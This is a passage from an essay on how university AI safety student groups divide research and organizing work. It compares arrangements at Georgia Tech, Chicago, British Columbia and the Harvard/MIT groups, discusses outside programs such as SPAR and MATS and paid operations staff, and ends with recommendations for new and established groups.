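Both Kidd and Kairos have an interest in the conclusion. Kidd acknowledged his, as a founder and field-builder. Kairos was hiring for ten jobs when it published the September announcement, and the April post advertised a new residency for generalists. The hiring review found that operations jobs were among the hardest to fill, but it found no solid evidence that the field had too few founders. The review is also not fully independent support, because it relied heavily on a handful of sources, with Kidd and MATS prominent among them.

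### If people reach useful work sooner

Kairos has also shortened its estimate of how long the most promising people in its programs take to make a difference. It originally estimated one to three years and now estimates five to nine months. The new figure covers roughly the top 10 percent of participants in its research program and the top 30 percent in Pathfinder, its program for group organizers. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led more people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. Part of the speedup therefore comes from people taking more personal risk, and a student who intends to finish a degree may not progress as quickly.

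Kairos took the new figure as a reason to support more university groups. With the Center for AI Safety's 20 percent discount, a recruit's work is worth about 37 percent more if it starts in seven months instead of two years. But an organizer's own research gains just as much if they can start equally soon. Pathfinder's participants are organizers, so the estimate suggests that some of them could start doing useful work in less time than an academic year of running a group.

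Most recruits will take longer than nine months to join an organization that does good research. An organizer at the University of Chicago estimated that a student with no research experience needs at least three years, even after the group has saved them about a year. An organizer who could join such an organization within nine months, and whose members mostly have no research experience, has a good reason to put research first.

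## How groups divide research and organizing between people

An organizer can put research first if other people are available to do the rest of the work. Some groups divide the jobs within one team, while others rely on outside research programs or paid staff.

### Specialists within one team

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative divides work among its organizers by how much they know about the field. In a July 2026 retrospective, it advised other groups to keep operational tasks away from "high-context" organizers, so that a research lead isn't filling out finance spreadsheets and a policy lead isn't handling the logistics of fellowship applications. Newer organizers do this work while learning about the field, and each meets with an experienced partner for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two. Newcomers first do a two-week work trial, because the group found it could learn little from applications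 and interviews about who answers messages quickly and will put in substantial time.

The experienced organizers spend the time they save on promising members, whom they recommend for research projects and send to workshops. The leaders together hold about four one-to-one conversations a week with new people. The experienced organizers have also done much of the group's research. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (Yixiong and Parv, 2025) reports that until then only the most involved members had done any research, most of whom were organizers. The arrangement therefore relieves organizers who do research of the paperwork, but they still have to run the group.

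In the 2025–26 academic year, the group accepted more than 150 people into its fellowships and had 50 to 100 active members. More than 15 members received paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety. The group called this an outlier year.

The division of labor may have contributed little to these placements. The organizers ranked their advice roughly by importance and put using newer organizers for operations last of four items, after investing in exceptional people, holding more one-to-one conversations and looking professional. They also said that almost everyone who had completed a competitive fellowship had shown an interest in AI safety early on, so the group may mostly have found people already heading into the field. Many were well qualified before they arrived. Of the roughly 58 people in the fall technical fellowship, 27 were master's or PhD students and 13 were not students.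 Research fellowships elsewhere were also expanding quickly that year, which made places easier to find.

One of the group's success stories is Parv, who became an organizer within about a week of a dinner with Yixiong and is now chief of staff at METR. His career is at least as good a reason to have people organize as it is to protect them from organizing.

A new group can't easily copy this arrangement because it has no experienced organizers to pair with newcomers and few newcomers to choose from. In 2025, over 90 percent of Georgia Tech's organizers and engaged members had come through its own intro fellowship.

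### Organizers as mentors or research managers

A student project needs a mentor to supply expert judgement, and often a research manager to keep the work on schedule and help members when they get stuck. Organizers have tried both jobs.

According to Yixiong and Parv, the Georgia Tech group had long struggled to find mentors. No professors there were actively interested in AI safety. SPAR, a program that matches people with mentors for three-month research projects, filled up quickly. In 2025 the group began using faculty as mentors and experienced organizers as research managers. More than 30 students answered a call for researchers in April, and six projects were running that summer.

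A year later, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative described a version in which organizers supplied the ideas, sorted people into teams and mentored them. The organizers expected only two of six projects to produce anything publishable, and both took far longer than they should have. It is unclear whether these were the same six projects as in 2025. Both the students and the organizers managing them reported a lack of time, which was the main cause of failure. Students also found it easy to say yes at the start and slack off later.

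The group tried asking more of the students. It had them choose mentors from SPAR's list, propose follow-up ideas and spend a week or two on a research sprint, and it offered to help them contact mentors afterwards. None of the students went on to pursue a project. The organizers also closed their self-directed training groups after only two of about 40 participants stayed involved. They concluded that a demanding curriculum needs close contact, but they weren't sure the lack of student research was worth fixing, since anyone who wants to contribute to AI safety must eventually take the initiative.

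At the University of Chicago, experienced organizers manage the projects, and mentors come from outside the group. An organizer there, replying to Yixiong and Parv, called this "overall successful" and said the mentors didn't need to give much time. Oxford's organizers similarly estimated in *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* (2022) that a student project took about an hour a week of an expert's time, though they later said they no longer endorsed everything in the post.

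Organizers at both Georgia Tech and Chicago had to keep the teams moving, but Georgia Tech's also had to supply the expert judgement. This may explain the difference in results, but the results are hard to compare. The Chicago organizer gave no count of projects or papers, and may regard a project as successful if it gives a first-year student some useful experience. Georgia Tech used the much harder standard of publishable work. An outside mentor also wouldn't have solved Georgia Tech's main problem, because its organizers would still have needed time to manage the projects.

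The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's job posting for a *Research Manager, AI Safety* in its fellowship program allots 70 percent of a full-time job to managing research, or about 28 hours of a 40-hour week. The manager meets fellows often, helps them debug their work and agrees on objectives with their mentors. A student organizer who has 15 hours a week for the whole group can't offer close to that much support, except perhaps to a single team.

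The Initiative wants research managers who understand the research process "from the inside", because they have to recognize a vague plan and see what is blocking someone. It doesn't require them to be active researchers, and it warns applicants who mainly want to lead their own research that the job may not suit them. A student organizer who manages projects could meet this standard by having completed one or two research projects, even without a current one.

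Organizers also disagree about which students should get these projects. The Chicago organizer wanted to give able first-years their first research experience, since SPAR was unlikely to accept them. Georgia Tech preferred to reserve projects for the best people and put them on highly competent teams. Another organizer in the discussion said that more than 95 percent of the new undergraduates who applied to do research with their group had previous exposure to technical research. Those students needed a first publication in AI safety. To help them get one, the group has to find a mentor who knows what is worth publishing, as well as run the schedule well.

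### Sending members to outside programs

A group can also leave research to outside specialists. The organizers from 13 groups who reported at most mixed success with in-house research in 2024 broadly agreed on referring members to programs such as SPAR and MATS, which would let groups concentrate on what can only happen on campus. Some argued that student groups were not especially well placed to teach basic research skills unless they had highly skilled graduate students, and that universities often offered undergraduates better first projects.

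They were less united on whether to stop running projects altogether. At a workshop that August, about 15 organizers voted on a list of claims about running groups. Seven agreed that research projects were generally a good next step after the introductory course, and five disagreed. With so few voters, a margin of two is weak evidence of what organizers in general think, and the claim didn't distinguish groups with good mentors from groups without them.

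Referring students to outside programs takes organizers very little time, but those programs reject most applicants. Kairos, which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for its fall 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. If it accepts 600, one applicant in ten will get in. Strong applicants have better odds, because many of the additional applications were weak. Students who have just finished an intro fellowship are usually not strong applicants yet. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative found that most of its graduates fell short of the standard for programs like MATS and had no obvious next step.

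In 2022, when many effective altruism groups were thinking of switching to AI safety, one writer on the Effective Altruism Forum took the case for outside programs much further and argued that a student club was the wrong model for the field. The writer said that fewer than 1 percent of members would ever get jobs in it, and that Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research organization, had recently had about 100 applicants for each technical research position, most of them underqualified. The writer concluded that recruiting widely wasted organizers' time, and added that clubs spent many hours on activities that improved nobody's skills. The writer wanted organizers to consider leaving their groups to work on recruitment directly, and to rely on the existing AGISF course and on workshops shared between universities.

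A commenter who helped run Georgia Tech's effective altruism group replied that the two employers had so many applicants because their job postings had almost no firm requirements. The commenter also argued that a safety club could be popular, since general AI clubs were popular even though good AI jobs were hard to get. The Georgia Tech group already had more than 35 people in an AI safety course and was considering a separate club. The commenter liked the idea of referring people to outside courses if organizers lacked time, but thought students engaged more with local, in-person activities. Someone else objected to strict hiring requirements and could immediately think of three leaders in the field without an undergraduate degree.

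The 1 percent figure now looks much too low for a strong group. Georgia Tech's 15 placements equal about a tenth of the number of people it accepted into fellowships that year, although some of the placements were in training fellowships and some of the members placed had probably joined earlier. The complaint about wasted time has held up better. Half of the participants in Georgia Tech's technical fellowships stopped attending, and the group is moving away from social events without a specific purpose after an unproductive mixer with another student organization.

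### Groups started by newcomers

The founders of the University of British Columbia group had little work to divide at first. Lucy and Josh were about to begin their final undergraduate year when they met organizers from other universities at a three-day workshop in May 2024. They found two more people and held a launch event that over 50 people attended. They accepted 32 of the 58 applicants to their first technical introduction.

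The founders could run the group without being researchers, but the programs it offered depended on who was available to lead them. Justice, who ran the technical training, had been through MATS and had time to work through the exercises beforehand. Nobody was available to lead an introductory course on governance, so the group ran a drop-in policy reading group instead.

Few of the 15 participants in the technical training dropped out over seven weeks of four-hour evening sessions, which Justice attributed mostly to luck and free dinners. They got only halfway through the first chapter of the curriculum, while groups that met for eight hours a week typically got halfway through the second. Some participants expressed interest in optional research projects over the reading break, but nobody did one. A later one-day project event, held without mentors in the week before final exams, attracted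 two people.

Although participants' career plans barely changed, the founders' careers advanced. Lucy spent the second semester in London on the Pivotal Fellowship, working on AI safety full-time, while the rest of the team took over more of the group. Each program had its own lead, and most needed little supervision. Both founders have since left to do direct work. They recommended organizing as a way into the field for people early in their careers but, like Justice, not for experienced safety researchers. The founders might have found another way in, but the group gave them a reason to contact professionals and a title that made this easier.

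Founders in their final year also leave quickly. Only one participant from the first term wanted to facilitate in the second, and Lucy and Josh struggled to find successors even though they knew from the start that they would need them. They had welcomed people with every kind of concern about AI, and were surprised that members worried about extinction were consistently outnumbered. Most members wanted to discuss present-day risks, which wasn't why the founders had started the group.

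Many universities have nobody willing to start a group. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a 2026 project with funding from Kairos, reported that only 37 of the top 100 US universities had one. Its organizers thought potential founders hesitated because they would have to trust their own knowledge enough to lead alone, and because founding a group took time and the most suitable students were often busy with other ambitious goals. They were considering spending some hours helping to organize new groups themselves, or having volunteers from established groups do so.

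### Paid staff and shared support

The Harvard and MIT groups have had professional help since their first year. In *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, Kuhan, Trevor and colleagues introduce the organization they set up in 2022 to increase the number of talented people working on risks from AI. Davies was apparently also a founder. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,170,000 for the two groups' operating costs, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024).

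Much of the staff's work is the kind that student organizers complain about. In 2026 the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative advertised a job, *Operations Associate*, with a salary of $84,000 to $90,000. During term the associate spends 20 to 30 hours a week, half to three quarters of a full-time job, on the MIT group, ordering meals, printing readings, booking rooms, scheduling sections and tracking expenses. HAIST estimates that this is enough time to run 13 sections. The Initiative told applicants, "This is not a research role", and listed familiarity with AI safety as an advantage, not a requirement.

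Other staff need to know more about the field because they decide what students learn or whom they meet. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Workshops and Events Lead* plans the Harvard and MIT weekend workshops, chooses guests from research organizations and helps to select participants. The Initiative wanted someone researchers would take seriously, and called familiarity with safety research a strong plus. A full-time organizer job at the MIT group, listed on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* (2026), included running programs and helping with strategy as well as logistics. In England, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub has looked for a programme manager to design and run workshops and fellowships.

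Most groups get money and advice instead of staff. Kairos's Pathfinder program pairs student organizers (fellows) with more experienced organizers (mentors) and pays for group expenses. When the program launched in 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* promised each group $500 to start and more once the group had a budget. Only some graduate students could get a stipend for their time. Topaz, co-director of Kairos, asked that fellows know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner, and that mentors have organized a group, typically for at least a year. Neither role requires research experience. The program has grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100.

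Kairos also wants to fund regional organizers who would each serve several groups. In *Head of Groups* (2026), its job posting for the person who would decide on such plans, Kairos asked for first-hand experience with university groups, knowledge of the field and good judgement about people, but not for research experience. Regional organizers were only an idea when the posting appeared, so there are no results yet.

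Sharing operations staff would make financial sense because few groups could afford their own. Kairos has $9.5 million to support nearly 100 groups over two years. That is about $47,500 per group per year, roughly half the salary of one operations associate in Boston.

It is also uncertain whether paid help leads organizers to do more research. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative hired its operations associate so that the MIT group's leaders could "do their best organizing work", but nobody has reported how the leaders spend the hours they save.

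### Choosing an arrangement

A new group without graduate students should probably follow the British Columbia model and leave out research projects. Its founders can teach an introductory course, learn the field along with their members, and refer the few who are ready for research to SPAR or a professor's lab. They should apply to Pathfinder early. If one of them wants to do research during term, someone else must be able to take over the organizing, as happened when Lucy went to London. A sole organizer is better off saving research for the summer.

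A new group can offer more if it finds a willing graduate student. The organizers surveyed in 2024 found graduate students hard to attract, and some thought the best approach was to offer them a position as a leader or mentor. The graduate student should run the technical program or advise a project that someone else manages, and undergraduates should handle tasks such as booking rooms.

Chicago's arrangement best suits established groups with mentors nearby. These groups should start with one or two projects, choose students who have a record of finishing their work, and appoint managers who have completed some research and have several free hours a week.

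If an established group has experienced organizers but no mentors, Georgia Tech's specialist team is a better model than its organizer-mentored projects. The group can also look harder for mentors. In 2025–26, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative met one-to-one with about eight professors it hadn't worked with before. The meetings led to several new projects, and at least six faculty members said they would contribute to a research center for AI safety.

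Paid operations staff make the most sense for large groups that run many sections, where logistics alone can take half a working week. Smaller groups in the same area could share one staff member. With that help, a leader could keep doing research during term and still have time for the conversations and teaching that depend on knowing the field.
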